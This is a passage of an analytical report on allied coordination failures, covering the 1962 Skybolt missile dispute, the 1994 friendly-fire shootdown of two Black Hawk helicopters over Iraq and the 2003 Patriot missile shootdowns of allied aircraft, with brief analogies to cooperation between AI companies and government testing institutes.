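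When the two men met, neither got the proposal he had been waiting for, and people on both sides began to suspect bad faith. Sir Arthur Harvey, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that he and some colleagues were "highly suspicious" of American motives. The Spectator's *Danger* (1962) repeated a hint from an American technical journal that Washington wanted to end the British deterrent. American officials speaking to reporters in Paris blamed the British for ignoring warnings. Kennedy complained at Nassau that the press in both countries had made his government look unfair.

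This explanation fits the evidence well, but it also suited Kennedy, who had asked for the report, because it meant that everyone had misunderstood each other and nobody had behaved badly. He evidently recognised the situation it described. According to a library's summary of Neustadt's book, he gave the report to his wife and told her to read it if she wanted to know what his life was like. He died five days later, so he had no time to change how his government dealt with allies.

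### Was it really a misunderstanding?

Some later writers think the British understood the warnings and let the crisis grow because an injured ally could ask for more. Their evidence includes the outcome, as Britain ended up with a much better missile than the one it lost. The warnings had also been public, and Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, reminded Thorneycroft that witnesses before Congress had been criticising Skybolt for two and a half years. But ministers who planned to use the cancellation would probably not have chosen to be humiliated in Parliament first, and Macmillan's remark about rumours suggests that he had discounted what he heard.

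Other historians have looked harder at American motives. In the summary of a talk at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, Matthew Jones argues that a speech McNamara gave at Ann Arbor in June 1962 helped to sharpen the quarrel over Skybolt six months later. In it, McNamara openly criticised independent allied nuclear forces. This is an important correction to Neustadt. A British MP had good reason to suspect that Washington wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, because the American defence secretary had more or less said so. Kennedy told Macmillan at Nassau that American policy had constantly aimed to discredit national deterrents.

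*The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, also disputes the official American claim that the decision was purely technical and financial. It attributes the cancellation mainly to changes in Kennedy's military policy and to his disarmament efforts. It's harder to show that Kennedy cancelled the missile in order to disarm Britain. Even in private, on 10 December, McNamara planned to let the British finish Skybolt themselves, and Kennedy's later offer to pay half would have kept their bombers useful for years.

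The two governments disagreed about whether Britain should have its own nuclear force, and better information would not have settled that. By the rough test from the beginning of this report, only part of the crisis counts as a coordination failure. If each side had known in early November what the other expected, they would still have argued over Polaris, but they would have had six weeks to do it in private instead of three days with the press outside.

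### Why allies avoid asking

Thorneycroft could have telephoned McNamara in November to ask whether Polaris was available, and McNamara could have asked what Britain would want if Skybolt were cancelled. The political scientist Glenn Snyder's work on alliances helps to explain why both questions were harder to ask than they seem.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Snyder described a tension between two fears. Abandonment is when an ally fails to give the support a state was counting on. Entrapment is when loyalty to an ally drags a state into a quarrel it would rather avoid. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that reducing one risk tends to raise the other, because firm support may embolden an ally, while attempts to restrain it may make it doubt the alliance and leave.

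At Nassau, Britain's fear of abandonment was easier to see than America's fear of entrapment. Macmillan said Britain needed its own force for occasions such as the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, "waved his rockets" at Britain while it was acting against American wishes. Macmillan did not want his country to be a "satellite". The only hint of the American fear came when he also mentioned the Iraqi threat to Kuwait, and Kennedy said he assumed that Britain did not mean to use nuclear weapons against Iraq's leader.

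Each fear therefore seems to make a different question awkward. A state that fears abandonment may not want to ask "what will you give us if you cancel?", because the question suggests that it could live with cancellation. It is more likely to ask for reassurance, and to get it, as Thorneycroft did in September. A state that fears entrapment may avoid asking "what do you need from us?", because it will then have to grant the request or openly refuse it. Saying nothing delays that choice, but the other side can easily mistake silence for agreement.

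This is an inference from Snyder's dilemma, and the Skybolt case supports it only weakly. Thorneycroft and McNamara also had ordinary reasons to keep quiet, such as a hostile Parliament and an unfinished budget. Frightened allies also sometimes ask blunt questions, especially when the danger is close.

### What kept the damage small

The danger was years away, because Britain had not expected to receive Skybolt before 1965 and its bombers were still flying. The Americans also had a better missile they could sell, and Kennedy and Macmillan were able to meet within days of the row and agree on an exception to American policy. These conditions allowed two close allies to misread each other for months without putting anyone in danger. The case is therefore good evidence of how such misreading starts, but it is not evidence that misreading ends in disaster.

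The alliance recovered quickly. In *British Defense Policy and NATO*, DeWeerd (1963) found that Britain's commitment to NATO had not suffered and that all three main British parties still supported it. Britain kept its nuclear force but still depended on an American supplier, much as its AI testing institute depended on access to American models in 2026.

The most serious damage may have been to Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, or Common Market. Macmillan had told Kennedy that a new missile agreement would have "absolutely none" of the feared effect on those negotiations. In January 1963 President de Gaulle of France vetoed British entry, and the jacket of Neustadt's published report describes the hasty settlement at Nassau as his excuse. De Gaulle may well have meant to refuse in any case.

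## The shooting down of two American helicopters over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq found two American helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. This took ten minutes, whereas the two governments in the Skybolt dispute had months to notice that they had misread each other. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died: 15 Americans, five Kurds, three Turks, two Britons and one Frenchman. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, published after friendly fire brought down American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, ranks the shootdown as the deadliest such incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War.

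The people killed were travelling for Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and 12 other countries protected Iraq's Kurds after a failed revolt in 1991. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The US Air Force's fighters and the US Army's Black Hawk helicopters belonged to the same task force, but different offices ran them. An air headquarters at Incirlik in Turkey planned the fighter flights. The Military Coordination Center, which dealt with Kurdish leaders and the Iraqi military, used the helicopters to visit villages. A radar aircraft, the AWACS (airborne warning and control system), flew over Turkey to monitor and direct both the fighters and the helicopters.

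An Air Force board under Major General James Andrus investigated the shootdown for six weeks and took testimony from 137 witnesses. Congress later asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check the board's work. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) corrected the board's findings on several points. The printed edition, GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, reproduces Andrus's opinion on the causes in full.

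By the rough test at the start of this report, the shootdown is a much clearer coordination failure than Skybolt. The AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had flown into the zone. If the fighter pilots had known this too, they almost certainly would not have fired.

### From take-off to the missiles

The helicopters left Diyarbakir in Turkey at 9:22, according to a timeline that Stars and Stripes (1994), the American military newspaper, took from the board's report. (Some other accounts put all the times an hour earlier.) They landed at Zakhu, just inside Iraq, where the coordination centre had its forward headquarters. At 10:35 two F-15 fighters took off from Incirlik to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft. Their pilots' briefing that morning had covered Iraqi missile sites and the political situation in Rwanda, but not the helicopters.

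| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:54 | The helicopters told the AWACS that they were leaving Zakhu for "Lima". The crew did not know that this meant Irbil, deep inside the zone, and did not look it up. |
| 11:05 | The F-15s checked in with the AWACS. Nobody told them about the helicopters. |
| 11:12 | The helicopters flew into mountains. Their signals, and the letter H that marked them, faded from the AWACS screens. |
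| 11:15 | The F-15s checked in with a command officer aboard the AWACS, who did not mention the helicopters either. |
| 11:20 | The F-15s entered the zone and picked up a low, slow aircraft 40 nautical miles away. The lead pilot challenged it electronically and got a friendly reply for a moment, then nothing. |
| 11:22 | He reported the contact. An AWACS controller answered that his own screen was clear. |
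| 11:23 | Friendly signals began to reappear on the AWACS screens, along with the H. |
| 11:25 | The lead pilot reported again, from 20 nautical miles. A controller confirmed a radar contact but did not say it was friendly. |
| 11:26 | The friendly signal became continuous. Nobody told the pilots. |
| 11:28 | The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and reported two "Hinds", a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The wingman said he saw two helicopters. The AWACS acknowledged the report. |
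| 11:30 | The lead pilot fired from about four nautical miles and hit the rear helicopter. His wingman then destroyed the other one. |

An hour later the coordination centre told the AWACS crew that two Black Hawks were missing. Only the number of people aboard had limited the harm.

### The schedule and the early entry

The operation's written rules required fighters to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the helicopters went to Zakhu so often that they had an official exemption from this rule, but nobody told the fighter pilots about it. The pilots therefore had reason to think that any aircraft already flying there was not on their side.

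A daily schedule called the Air Tasking Order should have corrected them. It gave flying times for other aircraft but listed the helicopters only "as required", because the coordination centre could not provide their times far enough in advance. Andrus found that the air headquarters did not ask for the details or receive them in time.

The American commander of the operation, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, thought this information was reaching everyone. He flew F-16 fighters himself and had seen the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 squadron's briefings. But that squadron's leader had obtained them on his own initiative, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron never flew such low missions, so it had not sought the schedules.

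### Codes and radios

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that lets an aircraft show it is friendly by answering a coded challenge. Its general signal, Mode I, had one code for Turkey and another for the no-fly zone. The helicopters were still using the code for Turkey in the no-fly zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever said it was wrong.

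Andrus concluded that the F-15s got no Mode I answer because the helicopters were using the wrong code. GAO disagreed. With the settings the pilots said they had used for some of their challenges, their displays should have shown any Mode I reply, whatever the code. They should also have shown the helicopters' Mode II reply, which was correct. The AWACS was receiving both signals at the time.

The failure of Mode IV, the encrypted signal, remains unexplained. On the day of the shooting, the lead pilot said he had received a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later he told the board that it had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a quirk of his equipment. Mountains may have blocked the signal, or the two helicopters' replies may have garbled each other. Either way, the pilots treated the lack of an answer as a sign of an enemy, though bad reception could just as well have caused it.

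The helicopters and the fighters could not hear each other because the helicopters had stayed on the en route radio frequency. One pilot from the same unit testified that he assumed the AWACS crew would tell him if they wanted him to change. Pilkington had heard the en route frequency described as a safety measure. It was meant to keep the helicopters in contact with the AWACS, because the fighters' new anti-jamming radios could not communicate with the Black Hawks' older ones. Fighter pilots could switch off the anti-jamming mode, but Black Hawks were missing from their list of aircraft types that required this, so changing frequency would not have let the helicopters and fighters hear each other.

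Helicopter pilots had warned of the danger in October 1993, when they complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. Leveson and colleagues take this from a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shooting. The Black Hawks got new radios only after the shooting.

### The crew that had tracked them

One AWACS controller, the enroute controller, was responsible for aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another, the zone controller, for aircraft inside it. The enroute controller should have handed the helicopters to the zone controller at the border. In practice he kept them, because they usually stayed close to the border and soon flew back. On 14 April he thought they were still near the border. The zone controller, who was responsible for the F-15s, had never taken charge of the helicopters.

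The surveillance officer, who tracked unidentified aircraft, believed her area ended at the 36th parallel, but the zone controller thought she was also covering his. Air Force regulations made her section responsible for unidentified aircraft throughout the zone. The senior director, who supervised the controllers, told investigators "No one is responsible" when they asked who was tracking the helicopters, according to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

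The crew was flying together for the first time. Its commander had flown one mission in three months and was not currently qualified. The crew had done one of two required simulator sessions, which used out-of-date maps and a list of friendly aircraft that left out Black Hawks. Experienced staff had come along to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and another was reading and napping in the rest area.

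Andrus found that four people aboard could have seen the friendly signals, but found no evidence that any of them recognised the signals. This differs from the ordinary volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone knows that the job still needs doing. Each crew member had some reason to think the helicopters were somebody else's job, and the H, the only reminder that the helicopters were there, had faded.

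### The visual check and the decision to fire

With no reliable electronic identification, the pilots had to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds as he flew past, about 1,000 feet to the side and 500 feet above. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks roughly where a Hind carries weapons, and neither pilot had seen a Black Hawk with these tanks. The Army had supplied the training photographs, which showed helicopters from the ground, as soldiers normally see them.

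The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds from further away, replied "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took it as agreement, which was understandable because his wingman that day was also his squadron commander. The wingman told GAO that, in hindsight, they should have made another pass.

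The command officer aboard the AWACS could have stopped the pilots. He represented the director of air operations, and the written rules required pilots to tell him whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. They didn't, but he overheard the intercept. He was thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and expected the pilots at least to announce their intentions or ask for guidance before they attacked. The board's legal adviser said the pilots had reason to believe that he was listening, so they could take his silence as permission while he waited for them to speak. McNamara and Thorneycroft had waited for each other in a similar way, but they had five weeks.

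The pilots' haste is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. About a week earlier, another command officer had ordered F-15 pilots to abandon an attack on an Iraqi aircraft, and they had ignored him several times before obeying. The director of air operations then told the F-15 pilots' representative that the command officer's word was final. Pilkington thought rivalry with F-16 pilots played a part. An F-16 had made the operation's only previous kill, and two more F-16s were due in the zone within 10 to 15 minutes. According to the operation's mission director, the F-15s had time to fly back to Turkey, refuel and return before the helicopters left the zone.

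The pilots probably did not ask about the helicopters because they wanted a kill, which is a private interest. That does not explain why they thought the helicopters were Iraqi. The shootdown required both the wish for a kill and the mistaken belief, since the pilots would have learned the truth if they had been patient and would not have fired if they had already known it.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an American army officer who studied organisations, wrote the best-known explanation of the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He argued that what people did every day had gradually moved away from the written procedures, a process he called practical drift.

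Planners first write one set of rules for the whole operation so that its parts will fit together. But on most days the parts hardly depend on each other, and each unit finds that some of the rules get in the way of its own work, so it adapts them. Nothing bad happens, so the changes become normal and newcomers learn them as standard practice. Each unit knows about its own changes but assumes that the others still follow the original rules. On the rare day when the units do depend on each other, their procedures no longer match.

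This describes the AWACS controllers well. Keeping the helicopters with the first controller saved two handovers per trip and worked as long as the helicopters stayed near the border. The trip to Irbil was the rare event. Drift also explains why the Black Hawk crews used the wrong code for so long without anyone objecting.

It explains some of the other failures less well. The list of older radios was wrong, so pilots who followed the written rules still could not have talked to the helicopters. And the F-15 pilots' failure to report to the command officer, a week after an explicit reminder, looks more like disobedience than slow, unnoticed change.

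Drift could also happen between an AI company and a government institute that tests its models. Suppose the institute's engineers regularly open an internet connection on a test computer to install software, and it never causes trouble. Without either side lying to the other, the engineers could come to see the connection as normal while the company still relies on a written rule that forbids it.

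### Missing controls and feedback

Leveson and colleagues start by listing what has to be true for the operation to be safe, for example that fighter pilots know who else is in the zone. They then go up the chain of command, asking who was supposed to make sure each condition was met, what that person believed, and how he would have found out if he was wrong.

The analysis traces the causes of the accident from the cockpit to the headquarters. When the operation's mission changed in September 1991, a reorganisation abolished the post responsible for coordination between the Army's coordination centre and the air headquarters. Nobody created a replacement or updated the plan. The centre's daily reports came too late for the next day's schedule, and there was no procedure for passing them to the air headquarters. The helicopter unit had sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three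 or four months.

Pilkington was the nearest person with authority over both sides. He attended the F-16 briefings and often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, but he had the mistaken impression that the AWACS was following the helicopters closely. There were no formal checks that would have corrected it.

Leveson's later book *Engineering a Safer World* describes the same problem in other settings. At a steel plant, a signal between two departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. After a rocket left a Milstar military satellite in the wrong orbit, investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the data loaded for the flight, because every group assumed another was doing it. The book also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where two groups worked on the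 same thing, although such areas were a small part of the whole.

Like Snook, Leveson and colleagues describe how the controllers' habits drifted from the official procedure, but they disagree with him on some details. Snook thought a broken computer terminal had contributed to the missed handover by making it harder for the two controllers to communicate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally did not hand over the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. This is a good objection, because it means that repairing the terminal would have changed little.

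Snook better explains why sensible people stopped following the rules without anyone deciding that they should. The systems analysis is more useful for preventing the next accident, because it identifies posts to fill and reports to send. Its weakness is that it relies on hindsight. An official who took part in the Air Force's inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes in this case, and a search for missing controls will find plenty in any organisation, including those that never have an accident.

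In AI partnerships, the distance to a common superior may matter most. The Army and Air Force units had a common superior at Pilkington's level, which was already too far away. An American company and a British institute have no common superior, so they would have to agree on someone to do the checking.

### Must such systems fail?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, because each adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks.

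A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to disprove Perrow's theory, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had done complex, dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, close attention to small errors and letting junior people stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's was stronger.

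Several facts about the shooting support Perrow's argument. Most of the equipment worked. The exemption for flights to Zakhu and the choice of radio frequency each made sense alone and became dangerous only in combination. The AWACS also carried many supervisors, and this redundancy seems to have helped each of them believe that somebody else was watching.

The tight coupling in Perrow's theory fits this accident badly. The helicopters were slow, posed no threat to the fighters and were flying away from the Kurdish area that the operation protected. The rules required the fighter pilots to slow down, but they chose to hurry. One more pass or one radio call would probably have saved everybody, so it is hard to call the accident inevitable.

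The Berkeley researchers could point out that this operation bore little resemblance to the ones they admired. Its AWACS crew had barely trained together, and the helicopter pilots' complaint about radar locks had changed nothing. Some of the habits the researchers recommended were present, and they worked. The F-16 squadron's leader found the schedule he needed, and a week earlier a command officer had called off the F-15s, which his successor did not do.

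On 13 April, the day before the shooting, the operation would have seemed reliable. It had flown over 50,000 hours in more than 1,000 days without a major accident. This is a serious difficulty for the Berkeley view, because if safe operations and lucky ones have the same record, nobody can tell them apart before an accident. The shooting could have been avoided by ordinary means, as the Berkeley group would expect. Perrow's warning applies more to the people in charge, who thought the number of safeguards they had made them safe.

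### Who was held responsible

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "shocking number" of individual failures when he presented the findings. Pilkington lost his command. The Air Force investigated 14 officers but tried only Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS senior director, for dereliction of duty, and the court-martial acquitted him.

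The pilots' wing commander, whom the Air Force had appointed to investigate their conduct, charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The Air Force dropped the charges after a hearing. The military judge who held it thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. Both pilots and several AWACS officers received letters of reprimand.

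At first the Air Force found both pilots still fit for aviation service. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force chief of staff barred them from flying for three years. He also barred three AWACS crew members from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

GAO thought gaps in the Air Force board's report might have affected these decisions. The report left out the pilots' duty to contact the command officer and wrongly stated that he had no power to make decisions. The board never learned of the order that had repeated this duty a week before the shooting. The wing commander who brought the charges relied on the board's evidence and gathered none of his own, so he probably did not know about the order either. But GAO accepted the board's overall account of the causes and said it was hard to predict whether a call to the command officer would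 have changed the outcome.

### What the military changed

Commanders began making changes the next day. They put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters, and gave the Black Hawks white-striped rotor blades and radios that could reach the fighters. Every aircraft now needed spoken confirmation that its Mode IV signal worked before it entered the zone. Crews had previously assumed that the equipment worked, and checking it took a few seconds on the radio.

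After the shooting, the Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. Pilkington's superiors also found an experienced F-15 pilot for his staff. He had asked for one several times before the shooting, but they had said they could not spare one.

An Air Force task force of more than 120 people concluded that the incident was not a sign of a wider problem in the service. But a team that inspected the operation itself soon after the shooting made over 40 recommendations, and a second team added 166 more in October 1995.

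## Air defences that shot down allied aircraft, Iraq 2003 and Kuwait 2026

In March 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both its crew. The soldiers operating the battery had about one minute to act, compared with ten for the F-15 pilots over northern Iraq, who could also see their targets. The soldiers could see only a symbol on a screen indicating that an enemy missile was flying straight at them. In April, the same type of weapon killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

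The weapon was Patriot, a ground-based system of radars, control stations and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The United States brought up to 40 Patriot batteries to the war, and four of its partners brought another 22. They did well at their main job, stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. None of the nine hurt anyone in the coalition.

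### What the computer decides and what the crew can stop

A Patriot's computer classifies each object on its radar, mainly by how the object flies but also by whether it answers a friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge. The possible labels include aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal.

In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort the missile in flight in either mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, criticises the automatic mode for giving crews few points at which they can correct the computer's reasoning instead of simply halting it.

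One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost nothing friendly would be there and people would accept great risks. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

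The Army changed its mind about automatic operation because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, and the Army was very pleased with the results. But Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of trusting such systems too much, but the people who developed Patriot and its training did not take his advice.

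In 2003 Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no general role against aircraft, but they could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The computer's label therefore affected who was allowed to decide whether to fire. If the computer classified an unknown aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could destroy it without asking anyone.

### The Tornado

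The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it in the middle of the night at about 18,000 feet, just after it had begun its descent. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated alongside the US Army, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

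The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared. They challenged the object, got no answer and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The computer defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, to cover the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado matched the definition. The board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have dropped the label.

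The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The encrypted signal, Mode IV, had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight, and they were set correctly. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. Pilots had procedures for returning with a broken IFF, though the instructions were misleading, but this crew had no reason to use them.

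The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode I, the unencrypted signal that every coalition aircraft used. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode I, and the power failure may have disabled both signals. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they knew little about what else was in the air. The board thought that with more information they would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

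Different headquarters were responsible for the aircraft and the battery. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defences, while a land headquarters in Kuwait commanded the US Army's Patriot units. Although each had liaison officers, whoever wrote the procedures for returning to Ali Al Salem did not allow for where the batteries were or which areas their missiles covered. The Tornado crew had every reason to think the published speed and height were safe, but following them took the aircraft into the line of fire of a Patriot crew who expected any friendly aircraft to answer their identification signal.

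By the rough test used for the earlier cases, this was a coordination failure, since the battery's crew would not have fired if they had known what the air operations centre knew about returning flights. A simple check could also have exposed the broken IFF hours earlier. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. He also recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off. American commanders had ordered a very similar check over northern Iraq in 1994, after the helicopters were lost.

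### An order with two meanings

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired, but they also wanted to keep the automatic mode for ballistic missiles. So they put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

The F/A-18 pilot died under this new procedure. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode with a target already on the screen, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once.

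The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit. It was a newer type that uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, and the seeker found the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board gives a slightly different account, in which the aircraft itself was misclassified. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Standby had turned an ordinary preparatory order into an order to fire, which was easy to miss because the wording was the same. Commanders had deliberately introduced standby as a safety measure in the middle of the war, so the change was not a case of practical drift, in which habits slowly move away from the rules. The battery crews could have corrected the mistake by replying that they were in automatic mode and would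 fire immediately, but they could not tell from the order that the director didn't realise this.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and mostly a product of hindsight. The crews had trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do.

In a third incident that spring, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American aircraft, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

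### Rare mistakes in a crowded sky

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 sorties for each missile, which the Board rounded down to 4,000. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by this much, even an accurate system can be wrong most of the times it reports an enemy.

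The following percentages are invented, but the ratio is the Board's. For every enemy missile, 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past. Suppose that 1 percent of them fail to answer an IFF challenge, which leaves 40 silent friends. Suppose that a tenth of those happen to fly in a way that fits the computer's definition of a missile. Four friendly aircraft then get a hostile label, or 0.1 percent of the total. If the computer also recognises 99 percent of real enemy missiles, the share of hostile labels that fall on friends is

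$$\frac{4000 \times 0.001}{4000 \times 0.001 + 0.99} = \frac{4}{4.99} \approx 80\%$$

A crew that trusts a hostile label under these conditions will be wrong four times out of five, even though the computer correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft and 99 percent of enemy aircraft. The computer would score very well in any test that used equal numbers of each.

The same settings produce very different results when fewer friends are about:

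| Friendly flights per enemy missile | Share of hostile labels that fall on friends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 80% |

A lone battery facing a missile attack with hardly any friendly aircraft nearby is close to the top of the table. Its crew should trust the label and fire quickly, as the Army had taught them. Near the bottom, the same training is dangerous, even though the equipment is unchanged. The crew can't tell from the computer which row they are in. They need to know how many friendly aircraft are flying, and the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked that information.

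Narrower settings would have mislabelled fewer friendly flights but missed more enemy missiles. If the computer mislabelled only 1 friendly flight in 10,000 but recognised only 90 percent of enemy missiles, the share of hostile labels applied to friendly flights would drop from 80 to about 31 percent. It would also miss one enemy missile in ten instead of one in a hundred, and the coalition feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads. To get the share down to 1 percent without missing any more missiles, the computer could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 400,000.

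The calculation is greatly simplified. A single flight could pass several batteries, each of which might make a mistake, and the Board thought there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. The batteries' chances of making a mistake are also not independent, because an aircraft with a broken IFF cannot reply to any of them. The F/A-18 case doesn't fit the model well, because the false label was first attached to a missile that did not exist.

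The real error rate was evidently much lower than 0.1 percent, at least for errors that ended in a shot. About one friendly flight in 20,000 was engaged, but by Hawley's count those mistakes made up two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The Tornado was labelled an anti-radiation missile, and that label was probably less likely to be correct than a ballistic missile label. The Board mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, so the label may never have been correct during the war.

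The war's planners could have done this sum roughly beforehand. Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that the problem never got enough support to be fixed properly. The people who ran the exercises therefore had good evidence that an aircraft that did not reply was often friendly, but the computer still treated silence as a sign of an enemy. The same arithmetic applies to other searches for something rare, such as monitoring an AI model's users for the few who intend serious harm.

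### Whether people can supervise such a system

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a battery's decisions, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode IV, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and connecting the different air defence systems better. The Board found that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were a long way from routinely sharing their data and producing a consistent picture of the airspace, and that a battery could be "very much alone". People tended to assume that the systems already did both.

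Hawley's evidence suggests that more human control is a less reliable remedy than it seems. People were at the controls in both shootdowns. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the one moment it is wrong. Michael Vane, an Army general, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

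His own remedy is to give crews long practice with difficult cases so that they learn when to doubt the computer. Before 2003 the Army had cut their training and given them less experienced operators. It drilled them in fixed procedures, which prepared them for the attacks in the manual but not for a friendly jet that looked like an attack. *Patriot Wars* also criticises how the Pentagon buys such systems, because officials set detailed requirements at the start and can seldom revise them when experience proves them wrong. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, cites the Patriot losses as evidence that flaws in software development contribute to such accidents, so better crews may be only part of the answer.

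Hawley still wants a highly automatic mode for some situations. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who approve every shot will be too slow. This is a problem for the Board's proposal, because crews need the automatic mode most when they have the least time to check that it is working properly. The lack of time also makes these accidents fit Perrow's theory of tightly coupled systems better than the helicopter case did. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", although the changes he thinks the Army should have made suggest that many were avoidable.

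After the F/A-18 was hit, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the particular shot. This stopped the mistakes, but Hawley points out that crews often have no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order more or less took Patriot out of action. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

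The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the decision to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley found these changes useful but insufficient. The courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one, and crews continued to make similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script.

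### Three American fighters over Kuwait

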